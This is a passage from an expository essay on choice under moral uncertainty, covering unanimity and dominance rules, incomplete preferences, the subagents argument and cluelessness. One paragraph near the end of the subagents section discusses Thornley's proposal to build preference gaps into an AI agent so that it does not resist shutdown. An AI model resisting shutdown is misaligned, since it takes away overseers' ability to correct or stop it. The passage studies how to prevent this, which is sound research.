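| Culture | Hall better than school | Reserve |
| Education | School better than reserve | Hall |
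| Beauty | Reserve better than hall | School |

The culture theory ranks the hall above the school, and neither of the other theories ranks the school above the hall, so the donor should choose the hall over the school. By the same reasoning, she should choose the school over the reserve and the reserve over the hall. Whatever she funds, the principle implies that she should have chosen something else. Hedden found this danger in replacing "at least as good for everyone" with "not worse for anyone".

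MacAskill's repair, Genuine Dominance over Theories, requires every theory that doesn't favour $x$ to give the agent equal reason to choose either option, so the principle now gives no verdict if any theory can't compare the two. It therefore gives no verdict on any of the donor's pairs, and the cycle disappears. When the candidate theories are all complete, Genuine Dominance uses the same test as the unanimity rule, but the agent should choose an option that passes, whereas the unanimity rule only permits her to.

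### Nearly certain that nothing matters

In 2006, Jacob Ross used dominance to argue that we can almost always ignore moral nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. Suppose you have 99% credence in nihilism and 1% in a theory on which you should steer a trolley left. That theory gives you a reason to go left, and nihilism gives you no reason to go right. So you should go left, even though you are almost certain the choice doesn't matter.

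MacAskill's repair blocks this argument. On Ross's description, a nihilist also denies that the two directions are equally good, so Genuine Dominance doesn't apply.

Tarsney (2018) repairs the argument in *Rejecting Supererogationism* with a definition of equality adapted from John Broome. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other, everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. If nihilism is true, nothing is better than anything, so any two options trivially meet the definition. But under the culture theory, the hall and the reserve aren't equal, because the hall is better than the school and the reserve isn't.

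The strengthened principle can't produce the donor's cycle. Suppose it recommended O over P, P over Q and Q over O. Some theory would have to rank O above P. That theory would also have to rank P above Q or equal to it, and either way O would be above Q. But then it couldn't rank Q above O or equal to it, as the last recommendation requires. In terms of value functions, nihilism behaves like a constant function, which never blocks an action, just as a reward of zero everywhere never blocks one. (A theory on which no two options could ever be compared would also count as treating them all as equal.)

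A harder objection is that some forms of nihilism also deny the dominance principle. Tarsney describes a view on which only fundamental physical things exist, so there are no reasons or obligations, and no statement about what anyone should do is true, including the statement that you should choose a dominant option. If you have 99% credence in this view, you can have at most 1% credence in the principle, and it seems odd that you should act on a principle you think is almost certainly false.

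Ross set such views aside by considering only nihilists who accept that it would be rational to act on moral reasons if you believed in them. Tarsney doubts that this is the most plausible kind of nihilism. He suggests instead that at least one principle of rationality applies to people whether or not they believe it. Otherwise anyone unsure about a principle would need a second principle for acting under that uncertainty, a third for uncertainty about the second, and so on without end. This regress is a reason to think that some principle has this status, but principles other than dominance could also stop it. Dominance has the advantage of following from several of the most likely alternatives, including maximising expected choiceworthiness.

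### Giving more than duty requires

Tarsney applies the same reasoning to supererogatory acts, which are good but go beyond duty. Suppose you can buy a $500 television or give the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. You are sure that giving is either a duty or supererogatory, but you don't know which. If it is a duty, giving is better and buying the television is wrong. If it is supererogatory, buying the television is permissible, but giving is still at least as good. Giving therefore dominates, and Tarsney concludes that you are rationally required to give, even if you think it is probably optional.

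The unanimity rule would permit you to give but not require it. To derive a requirement, Tarsney also needs the premise that choosing a dominated option is irrational, which some accounts of supererogation deny. On one such account, you may always do what is best for yourself, even if you have more reason overall to do something else, as long as you don't violate a moral constraint such as the ban on breaking promises. If you have 60% credence in that account, you can have at most 40% in the dominance principle. Tarsney replies that even if moral rules may have to make allowances for human weakness, standards of rational consistency don't.

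On the account he finds most plausible, you can set aside your reasons for giving, and you do so by choosing the television. Whichever option you choose is then the one you have most reason to choose. Tarsney adjusts the principle so that it compares the options on the assumption that you choose each in turn. If you give, giving is best on both theories. If you buy the television, the lenient theory supports your choice but the strict one doesn't, so the adjusted principle still favours giving.

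The argument also requires the lenient theory to rank giving at least as high as buying the television when your own interests count too. If that theory can't compare them, dominance doesn't apply, and Broome's definition doesn't help. Tarsney thinks we can compare helping others with helping ourselves, because we judge that saving a drowning child matters more than a new pair of shoes, and that giving up every personal interest for a stranger is unreasonable. But we can be sure about these extremes and still be unable to compare the options in cases between them, which include many donations. His better point is that we admire someone who gives more than she must, and don't think equally well of someone who gives only the minimum.

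For giving in general, he concludes that you should give at least until giving more might be worse overall. He accepts that people may disagree about whether a family should live on $50,000 a year instead of $60,000 to save about three lives a year, but he expects nobody to think that the family would make things worse overall by giving $1,000.

The argument is stronger when the donor is only choosing where to give. Suppose a billionaire donates $1 million a year to an art museum, and a friend suggests funding a life-saving health programme in poor countries instead. Both options cost her the same, so even egoism, on which only her own interests matter, need not rank the museum higher. If she has made no promise to the museum, Tarsney thinks it obvious that she has more reason overall to fund the health programme.

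Many of these conclusions favour utilitarianism, because it ranks nearly every pair of options while other theories often permit both. If you have any credence in classical utilitarianism, dominance can never require you to choose an option that produces less utility. Other theories can also prevent dominance from requiring the option with more utility, but only when they rank the alternative higher.

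### Meat and abortion

Eating meat and having an abortion look like good cases for dominance. Abstaining is almost certainly permissible, while acting may be seriously wrong. Dan Moller described this as an asymmetry of moral risk. But people also have non-moral reasons for their choices, as this invented example shows:

| Option | Animals matter a lot | Animals hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | −100 | +1 |
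| Eat vegetables | 0 | 0 |

Vegetables don't dominate meat, because the second theory gives meat +1 for being a nicer meal. If the columns shared a scale, 5% credence in the first theory would make meat the worse choice, since $0.05 \times (-100) + 0.95 \times 1 = -4.05$. Without a shared scale, the −100 and the +1 show only that the theories disagree. The unanimity rule therefore doesn't permit a switch from the default, whether that default is eating meat or being vegetarian.

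One response is to count only moral reasons, which makes the nicer meal irrelevant, so abstaining dominates. But as Tarsney says in his dissertation, this assumes that moral reasons always override other reasons, which is controversial. A reasonable person has some credence in theories that reject this assumption, and abstaining doesn't dominate once those theories are included.

The argument can still work for particular people. If you enjoy vegetables as much as meat and they cost no more, you may be sure that the vegetarian meal is at least as good overall. Fewer people could say the same about avoiding abortion, because continuing a pregnancy can have large effects on someone's health, work and family.

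### Does dominance require certainty?

Tarsney's most general objection applies even to these favourable cases. Dominance requires every theory in which you have any credence to rank an option at least as high as the alternative. But many philosophers hold that you should never have zero credence in something unless logic rules it out. Tarsney agrees, and thinks you shouldn't be completely certain even that torturing babies for fun is no better than leaving them alone. If he is right, you will always have a little credence in some theory that ranks the alternative higher, so dominance will never apply. The reversed reward functions that behaviour can't rule out prevent dominance in the same way.

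He concludes that dominance arguments have force only because they approximate some way of weighing theories. Suppose you have credence $p$ in a theory on which giving is better by $s$, and a tiny credence $\delta$ in one on which it is worse by $t$. All other theories rank the options equally. Weighing favours giving whenever

$$p\,s > \delta\,t.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the stakes on the opposing theory would have to be at least 300 times as large to change the answer. You don't need to know the exact exchange rate if you are confident that it isn't that extreme.

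However, this argument has two problems that dominance with certainty avoids. It brings back a rough form of the comparison that dominance was supposed to avoid, so if there is no fact about how $s$ compares with $t$, you can't know that the ratio is below 300. It also fails if you have any credence in a theory with unlimited stakes.

Someone who wants to rely on dominance alone could reply that some moral claims are certain. Tarsney grants that it is more plausible to keep an open mind about every empirical claim than about every moral one. Uncertainty about the facts, such as whether a donation will accidentally do harm, needn't rule out dominance either, because we can include it when calculating expected values under each theory.

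Another reply is that the admissible set contains the theories an agent has not excluded, and she may exclude one by argument without claiming that her credence in it should be exactly zero. This makes the rule usable, but its guarantee covers only the theories that remain. If she excludes theories merely because they are improbable, she is using a looser rule. Tarsney also points out that dominance in game theory depends on an idealised certainty that people rarely have in real choices. This makes the problem less specific to ethics but does not solve it.

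### Dominance between probabilities

A different principle can give a verdict even when theories disagree. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* applies it to theories that forbid certain acts, such as breaking promises, even when those acts would have better consequences. Defenders of such theories need to say what to do when you are unsure whether an act is forbidden.

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Which ticket pays more depends on how the coin lands. But both have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the tails ticket can pay $2, so the tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket.

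In Tarsney's main example, you have a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. Perhaps you don't remember whether you promised, or you remember promising but were on strong painkillers and aren't sure that the promise binds you. If you have no obligation, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. Keeping a binding promise is better than anything else, and breaking one is worse than anything else. Tarsney writes these as $+\infty$ and $-\infty$, though very large finite numbers would do. Let $p$ be the probability that you have a binding promise:

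| Chance of a value of at least | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 1 | 1 |
| +5 | 1 | $1-p$ |
| +20 | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| +∞ | $p$ | 0 |

Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level exactly when $p \ge 1-p$, so you should help Petunia if $p$ is at least one half. If your team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10, the game's chance of reaching 20 falls to $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-p)$, and the threshold for $p$ drops to 0.4.

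Stochastic dominance ranks the options even when expected value cannot. If breaking a promise has a value of $-\infty$, then even a tiny risk of breaking one gives the game an expected value of $-\infty$. If each option also has some chance of fulfilling an obligation, neither has a defined expected value. Stochastic dominance also ranks more options than unanimity does here, because it can rank painting above the game even though the game is better if you have no obligation.

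The extra verdicts require you to rank outcomes from different theories in a single order, and to decide that keeping a binding promise is better than a free afternoon at the game. The threshold of one half depends on this ranking. If keeping the promise only avoided a wrong, and painting was worth 5 either way, painting could never be worth 20, and it would stochastically dominate only if you were certain that you had promised. Tarsney notes that enough uncertainty about other sources of value can remove this dependence and even bring the threshold close to zero.

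A threshold of one half also seems too lax for serious wrongs. A judge shouldn't sentence someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that avoiding stochastically dominated options may be only a minimum requirement, and that other principles could require more caution.

Separate risks can also add up. In a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. A skier who is starting an avalanche by accident is innocent, and you must not shoot him. If each skier independently has a 45% chance of being innocent, the risk that a given shot kills an innocent person is below the threshold of one half, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 70%. Tarsney judges each shot separately. He admits it is awkward that, on this approach, you may kill both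 with one bullet only if you could also have shot each of them separately.

### How many choices does dominance settle?

When theories can rank two options equally, dominance is more common than in the earlier figures for independent rankings. Suppose five theories rank an option and the default independently, and any theory that doesn't rank them equally is as likely to favour one as the other. If no theory ever ranks them equally, the chance that the option dominates the default is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If every theory ranks them equally half the time, the chance is $0.75^5 - 0.5^5$, or about 21%. If one of the five is a utilitarian theory that never ranks them equally, and the other four do so half the time, the chance is $0.5 \times 0.75^4$, or about 16%.

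But the choices that trouble people are often difficult because plausible theories rank the options in opposite orders. MacAskill and his co-authors describe a carbon tax that would leave people now alive worse off and future people better off. If one theory gives much more weight to the present and another treats all generations alike, neither imposing the tax nor rejecting it is better on both. Plausible theories also conflict over the footbridge case, most decisions about abortion and many about eating meat.

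Dominance works best when the options require about the same sacrifice from the agent and differ mainly in a feature that no theory she takes seriously counts against an option. A donor who has decided to give away a fixed sum, or someone choosing between two meals she likes equally, may be in this position. Even then, she must have ruled out the theories that would reverse the ranking. Dominance therefore settles only a small share of the moral choices that people find hard. Alice can still use it to choose the cheaper of two equally reliable suppliers of nets, but it can't settle whether she should skip the restaurant if any theory she takes seriously ranks her dinner above the nets.

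## Outcomes, gambles, single steps and whole plans

The unanimity rule doesn't specify what counts as one action. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two projects could judge the toss as a whole, or wait and judge whichever project comes up. It could also judge two trades together as one plan, or judge each trade separately. This choice matters because, with the same set of admissible value functions, the rule can permit a gamble or plan as a whole but forbid every part of it.

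### A small bonus in a closed box

Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) examines people who have no preference between two prizes and still have none when one gets slightly better. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* sets out Hare's puzzle with two closed boxes. A fair coin decides which box holds a voucher for a ski holiday and which holds one for a beach holiday. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box. You can't see inside, and adding $20 to either holiday wouldn't make you prefer it to the other.

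Suppose there are two candidates. One values the ski holiday at 100 and the beach holiday at 0, the other reverses these numbers, and both value $20 at 1.

| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected value, ski candidate | Expected value, beach candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | Ski + $20 | Beach + $20 | 51 | 51 |
| Regular | Beach | Ski | 50 | 50 |

If the default is the regular box, the unanimity rule permits a switch to the larger one while the boxes are closed, but never once they are open. After heads, switching gains 101 under the ski candidate and loses 99 under the beach candidate, and after tails it's the other way round. An agent that looks inside first therefore keeps the regular box, and looking makes it $20 worse off in expectation under both candidates.

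Hare describes the puzzle as a fork in the road for decision theory. He cautiously endorses one branch, the unanimity ranking of gambles, which he calls prospectism. On the other branch, you may take either box.

The simplest argument for the larger box is that before anyone adds the $20, both boxes offer the same prizes with the same chances, so you should be indifferent between them. Adding the $20 improves the larger box however the coin landed, so the larger box must now be better than the regular one. Hare adds that anything you can say for the regular box, such as that it may hold the ski holiday, is equally true of the larger one.

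The step that people dispute is the initial indifference. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, derive it from cases without any gaps in preference. Suppose you could also win nothing, which is worse than either holiday in every way you care about. You shouldn't mind whether heads brings the ski holiday and tails brings nothing, or the reverse. The same goes for the beach holiday and nothing. Now consider four gambles on a fair die:

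| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ski | Beach | Nothing |
| Second | Nothing | Beach | Ski |
| Third | Beach | Nothing | Ski |
| Fourth | Beach | Ski | Nothing |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping a holiday with nothing, so you should be indifferent between adjacent gambles and, by transitivity, between the first and the fourth. Those two give the same result on a 5 or 6. Ignoring that shared result leaves two gambles that each give an even chance of ski or beach, with the prizes swapped. You should therefore be indifferent between the two boxes before the $20 goes in.

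The argument needs only transitivity and a form of independence, so anyone who already uses the unanimity rule has little reason to resist it.

### The case for leaving the $20

However the coin landed, you don't prefer what is in the larger box to what is in the regular one. In 2014, Miriam Schoenfield and, in a separate paper, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield argued that you are then free to take either box. If you know you would have no preference after seeing the prizes, it seems odd that you should be rationally required to have one beforehand.

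Francis and Gustafsson reply that you can't always adopt the attitude you would have with full information. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two otherwise identical boxes gets the $20. You know that you wouldn't be indifferent if you could see inside, but you should be indifferent now. Likewise, if you knew how a coin would land, you would prefer one of the two bets on it to not betting, but without that knowledge, not betting may be the only sensible choice. So defenders of refusal need to explain why a lack of preference, in particular, should carry over from the informed state to the uninformed one.

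Doody thinks neither side's main principle will persuade the other. People who take the larger box believe that only prizes and their chances matter. Those who think refusing it is permissible care about how the two boxes actually compare, and so about which prize goes with which side of the coin.

The case for refusal also depends on why there are several candidates. If one of them is right but you don't know which, the larger box has the higher expected value whichever it is, so refusing that box gives up $20 and gains nothing. You would lack a preference after seeing the prizes only because you still wouldn't know which candidate was right. Refusal is more defensible if there is no right answer about the two holidays.

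### A toss between two forbidden projects

Once the trustees of the marsh add the grazing candidate, they can build neither the visitor centre nor the closed lagoon. But they can toss a coin between them:

| Option | Visitors | Jobs | Wildlife | Grazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor centre | +9 | +6 | −1 | +3 |
| Closed lagoon | 0 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Coin toss | +4.5 | +4 | +1 | +1 |

The toss beats the default for all four candidates, and so does any lottery that gives the centre a chance between 25% and 75%. But whichever project wins the toss, some candidate will rank it below the default. If the trustees then apply the rule again, they will cancel the project, so the toss is useful only if they commit to its result beforehand.

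This conflicts with a principle that *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) calls Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. Negative Dominance allows you to prefer the larger box, because a ski holiday with $20 is better than a ski holiday. Unlike the principle behind refusal, it does not conflict with stochastic dominance, so it is harder to dismiss.

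Tarsney and colleagues use it to argue against incomparable values. Suppose nobody can rank an artist's life against a banker's. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which a banker. In a second lottery, both become artists on heads, with slightly better lives than the artist has in the first, and both become bankers on tails. Each person still has an even chance of either life, but the artist's life is now better, so the second lottery seems better for everyone. But none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first.

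Two candidate value functions show how the unanimity rule handles this. One assigns 10 to an artist's life and 0 to a banker's, the other does the reverse, and both assign 1 to the improvement. The first lottery is worth 10 under both candidates. The second is worth 22 or 0 under one and 2 or 20 under the other, which averages 11 each time. The rule therefore ranks the second lottery higher and violates Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues think that accepting this violation is the most natural position for people who accept incomparability, especially if they understand it as indeterminacy between complete rankings. The drawback is that they can no longer say that you may always defer to your informed self.

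Francis and Gustafsson offer a one-person counterexample to Negative Dominance. Suppose a job offers you a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. You value money and days linearly, but can say only that a day is worth between $1,000 and $4,000. At $1,000 a day, the fixed package is better than the one with 55 days but worse than the one with 5. At $4,000 a day, the reverse is true, so you can't rank the fixed package against either outcome of the gamble. But the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days, so it would be strange not to prefer the fixed package.

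### A committee with vetoes

Sequences of choices raise the same question. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee that makes a trade only if no member objects. For example, one member likes pepperoni on a pizza, another likes mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both together, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or the reverse. As under Bewley's rule, nobody can lead them through a cycle of trades that leaves them worse off than when they started.

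Any finite ranking without cycles can come from such a committee. For each pair of options that the ranking leaves open, write down two complete rankings that keep all the existing preferences, one with the first option on top and one with the second. If each of these belongs to a member, the members agree on exactly the original preferences. (The representation theorem for value functions does the same for gambles.)

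Usually a much smaller committee is enough, and the smallest number of members needed is called the ranking's order dimension. If pizzas can have any combination of ten toppings, and adding a topping always improves a pizza, the ranking covers 1,024 pizzas and has an order dimension of ten. But a hundred options with no preferences between any of them need only two members, with opposite rankings, so the order dimension doesn't measure how many pairs of options are left unranked. With infinitely many options, it can be infinite.

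The order of the offers can affect what the committee ends up with. If pepperoni comes first, the committee keeps it until someone offers both toppings. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, in which traders make only the trades that suit them and past trades determine who is rich enough to influence later ones.

### A contract about pizza

Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with a committee like this. He changed his mind after an argument from a colleague, which Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop with another pizza example. John and David must share one pizza and have these values:

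| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so making both trades would raise each person's value by 1.

Wentworth and Lorell suppose that three random offers will arrive. John and David could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes, but if the second trade comes up too often, David may lose more than he gains. They can remedy this by drawing lots when they sign the contract, so that each gives up his veto only with some probability.

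We can calculate a contract if we assume that they start with cheese and that each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four pizzas. The table shows their chances of ending up with each pizza, out of 64:

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Only John gives his up | Both give theirs up | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
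| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |

Under the contract, John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 2/3. The only effect is to shift a probability of 3/64 from mushroom to pepperoni, which raises each person's expected value by 3/64, or about 0.05.

Giving up both vetoes for certain would also benefit both of them, by 1/64 for David and 7/64 for John. But this depends on exactly how much they value each pizza. If David valued anchovy at 3.9 instead of 3, he would lose. The benefit of the contract with the lottery depends only on how they rank the pizzas, because that contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged.

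### The claim that gaps don't last

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these will tend to fill them, until it acts as if it had a single value function. The argument needs several premises:

1. Everyone on the committee prefers some option B to another option A, but the committee can't rank a third option C against either. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.
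2. The committee judges each trade separately and refuses it if any member's value falls.
3. Offers to trade A for C and C for B both have some chance of arriving, and the members agree on the chances.
4. The members, or whoever designs the committee, can bind it in advance.
5. Whoever binds it looks ahead and doesn't leave a gain for everyone unused.

The chance of ending with C rises continuously with the probability that the first veto is dropped, and falls with the probability that the second is dropped. The members can therefore choose the two probabilities so that the chance of C stays the same while probability moves from A to B. They can repeat this until no such triple of options remains.

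Any remaining gaps then behave like ties. If the committee can't rank X against Y and can't rank Y against Z, it can't have a preference between X and Z either, because those three options would form another triple. The options therefore fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a complete ranking of the groups. In the pizza contract, David has a one-in-three chance of keeping his veto. If he does, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but both are above mushroom and below sausage, so the committee can treat them as equal.

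Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument awkwardly has the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They answer that a far-sighted designer, evolution or the training of a machine-learning system could shape the preferences of a short-sighted agent. They also admit that if the members disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that suits them all, though bets or insurance might help.

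### Looking ahead without filling the gaps

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the second premise by describing another way to choose, the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good under every one of its value functions and better under at least one. It then picks freely from the rest. If John and David know that the offers will be anchovy and then pepperoni, they won't stay with mushroom, because accepting both offers is better for each of them. But if the only choice is between mushroom and anchovy, they may take either, so they can avoid dominated plans without filling the gap in their preferences.

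Thornley thinks this leaves the argument with a dilemma. A far-sighted agent doesn't miss out on the pepperoni, so it has nothing to fix. A short-sighted agent may miss out on it but doesn't know that it has, so it sees no reason to change its preferences.

The remaining case is a far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent, and filling gaps in the agent's preferences doesn't always help there either. Suppose the agent must choose between two unranked options, A and B. In half of cases, choosing B would later let it get a better version of A, and in the other half, choosing A would later let it get a better version of B. Whichever fixed preference the designer installs, the agent has a 50% chance of ending up with something worse than it could have had. If B is the better first choice in 60% of cases, a fixed preference for B cuts that chance to 40%, while an agent that looks ahead can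 avoid the problem altogether.

Wentworth replied that even far-sighted agents rarely know which offers are coming. When John and David decide whether to trade mushroom for anchovy, they may not know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley answered by treating the first trade as a gamble. Suppose they have agreed to accept pepperoni if it is offered, and let $p$ be the chance of that offer. John's expected value from the trade is $3p + (1-p)$, or $1 + 2p$, compared with 2 for keeping the mushroom, so the trade is acceptable to him if $p$ is at least one half. David gains from it at any $p$. Below one half, keeping the mushroom and making the trade are unranked, and John can refuse without choosing a dominated gamble.

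Another commenter objected that he would still be making a mistake. If the pepperoni offer comes, trading is better for both men than keeping the mushroom. If it doesn't, they have anchovy, which they can't rank against mushroom. So the trade is sometimes better and never worse. But this argument judges gambles one result at a time, as the case for refusing the $20 did. Thornley showed that requiring agents to prefer every option that is sometimes better and never worse leads to cyclic preferences. Francis and Gustafsson make the same criticism.

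Sami Petersen, also in 2023, gave a formal version of Thornley's reply. He traced the result in *Why Not Subagents?* to the assumptions that the agent looks only one step ahead and that it leaves the default only for something it prefers. He proved that under other assumptions an agent can keep its preference gaps and still avoid dominated plans, however large the problem. An agent that doesn't foresee some offers may still go wrong, but this is because of its beliefs, and an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistakes.

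These replies show that the pressure to fill gaps isn't inevitable, but they don't show that gaps will last. This matters for Thornley's earlier proposal to use gaps in an AI agent's preferences to stop it from resisting shutdown. He concedes that such an agent may have no reason to protect its gaps, since filling them needn't lead to any choice that it currently ranks as worse. Its past choices also restrict its later ones, because it mustn't settle for anything worse than an option it has turned down.

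### What packages add

The Caprice Rule allows any undominated plan, so it is looser than the unanimity rule. But an agent can also apply the unanimity rule to whole plans. Suppose it picks a licensed plan that no other plan dominates, and keeps to the default when there isn't one. If the list of plans is finite, the agent never follows a dominated plan, because either the default is undominated or some undominated plan dominates it and is therefore licensed.

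Combining proposals can greatly increase the chance of finding an improvement that every candidate endorses. Suppose an agent has $N$ candidates and $k$ proposals, and each candidate is equally likely to gain or lose from each proposal, independently of the rest. The agent may choose between the proposals by lottery, with any probabilities. A lottery that every candidate ranks above the default then exists with probability $P(N+k, k)$, where $P$ is Wendel's formula. The counting argument behind that formula applies again if we temporarily let each proposal's share in a mix be positive or negative. The $k$ boundaries where a share is zero and the $N$ boundaries where a candidate's gain is zero divide the possible mixes into regions. We need the region where all the shares and all the gains are positive.

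For 20 candidates, this gives:

| Proposals | Chance that one passes by itself | Chance that some lottery passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.003% | 92% |
| 40 | 0.004% | over 99% |

In the example about Lockhart's rule, the two acceptances gained (+3, −1) and (−1, +3), so they would fail separately and pass together. If the losses were 4 instead of 1, each proposal's gains would add up to −1, so any combination would leave some candidate worse off. In general, some lottery over the proposals benefits every candidate if and only if no weighting of the candidates gives every proposal a total gain of zero or less. An agent that uses every such lottery therefore stops only where the default is at least as good as every proposal under some weighting. There it behaves like an agent with a complete ranking, and Wentworth and Lorell's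 claim is right to that extent. But the agent never had to choose the weighting, and it might have stopped at a different one if it had started from a different default.

To use a package, the agent must estimate in advance how each part will affect every candidate, and it must carry out later parts even if a candidate would veto them by then. Once John and David have the anchovy, David would rather stop, so John needs a binding promise from David before the first trade. A single agent with both value functions can bind itself by keeping mushroom as the default for the whole plan. Stopping at anchovy is worse than mushroom for John's candidate, but going on to pepperoni is better than mushroom for both. If the agent resets the default to anchovy after the first trade, David's candidate blocks the second.

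Even a binding promise doesn't help if the second offer never comes, because John is then left with a pizza he likes less than the one he gave up. The trustees would take the same kind of risk by draining the marsh to rebuild the sluice. They should include the chance that the money runs out halfway in their assessment of the plan, and start only if no candidate ranks the whole gamble below leaving the sluice alone.

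## The charge of paralysis and looser rules

Rebuilding the sluice would affect the marsh and the town beside it for decades. If the trustees keep enough candidates, at least one will probably rank the work below leaving the sluice alone. The charge of paralysis is that this happens to every plan of any importance:

1. Every value function that the agent hasn't ruled out is admissible.
2. For almost any action with large consequences, some admissible candidate ranks the action below the default.
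3. The agent may not take an action that any candidate ranks below the default.

The agent can therefore do almost nothing of consequence. The third premise is part of the unanimity rule, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny one of the first two premises or loosen the rule.

### Two charities and the distant future

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) gives the strongest version of the argument, although its candidates are beliefs rather than values. Mogensen compares two charities. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it achieves something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. The same $7,500 would therefore buy between two and ten such outcomes.

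But saving lives also changes the size of the population. More children survive, but parents may respond by having fewer, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A bigger population could bring more inventions or do more damage to nature. Either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites a conservative estimate by Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by one in 100 million is worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, raising the risk by one in $10^{15}$ would cancel out ten saved lives. Mogensen argues that our evidence is too poor to exclude such tiny effects in either direction. A reasonable set of probability distributions would then include one under which Make-A-Wish does more good.

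He uses a permissive rule called maximality, which allows an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution. The donor may therefore give to either charity. Under the stricter unanimity rule, the same doubts rule out both gifts if the default is to keep the money, even though giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation is far better than keeping it under some of the distributions.

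*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* (2025) argues that Mogensen still understates how uncertain we are. The title of Kruus's *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) refers to the corresponding problem for values.

### How wide the set has to be

Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set must be so wide. This would follow from the principle that your probabilities should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, but he rejects that principle because of an example from the philosopher James Joyce. You draw a coin from an urn in which every coin with a chance $p$ of landing heads is matched by another with a chance $1-p$. Your coin's chance of landing heads could be anything, but your probability of heads should be exactly one half.

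Ignorance can therefore cancel out when it is symmetrical. Mogensen doesn't think this helps with bed nets, because we have specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. He argues largely from intuition that the set must be wide, and thinks the burden of proof falls on those who deny it. He is inclined to believe the usual ranking of the charities, but doesn't know how to defend it.

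The first premise is equally hard to settle for values because, as Tarsney argued, few moral theories can be excluded with certainty. An agent could set aside theories it finds very improbable, but it would then be following a looser rule.

### Unanimity in politics

Political theorists have studied this problem for longer. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished two costs of a voting rule. The first is the external cost people bear when others impose decisions on them, which falls to zero under unanimity. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because each voter can hold out for a better deal. They argued that the best rule minimizes the total. Value functions don't bargain, so an agent with several candidate value functions avoids hold-outs, but it still misses improvements.

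In 1969, Douglas Rae asked which rule someone should choose if they don't know how they will vote on future proposals and want the result to match their vote as often as possible. Here is the calculation for five voters who are each as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it:

| Votes needed | Result matches your vote | You lose a change you wanted | You get a change you opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
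| 3 of 5 | 69% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 62% | 34% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 53% | 47% | 0% |

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves that under this assumption about votes, people prefer simple majority to every other rule that treats voters alike and never counts extra support against a proposal.

Rae's test treats a missed improvement and an unwanted change as equally bad. Suppose instead that an unwanted change is $c$ times as bad. With five voters, requiring unanimity rather than four votes changes the result only when a proposal has exactly one opponent. Rejecting that proposal disappoints four people to protect one, so unanimity is the better rule only if $c$ is above 4. With 100 voters, $c$ would have to be above 99. This is a powerful objection to unanimity if the value functions belong to people with similar stakes. It is weaker if they are rival hypotheses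 about value, because their gains and losses may have no common scale.

### Enough for everyone

The second premise is about how often candidates disagree, which the length of the list doesn't determine. As the results on correlated gradients showed, even a small shared tendency can preserve a common improving direction, and packages can pass when their parts fail. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives a reason to expect shared improvements on a very large scale. If humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, there could be futures that nearly everyone strongly prefers to the present, which he calls Pareto-preferred.

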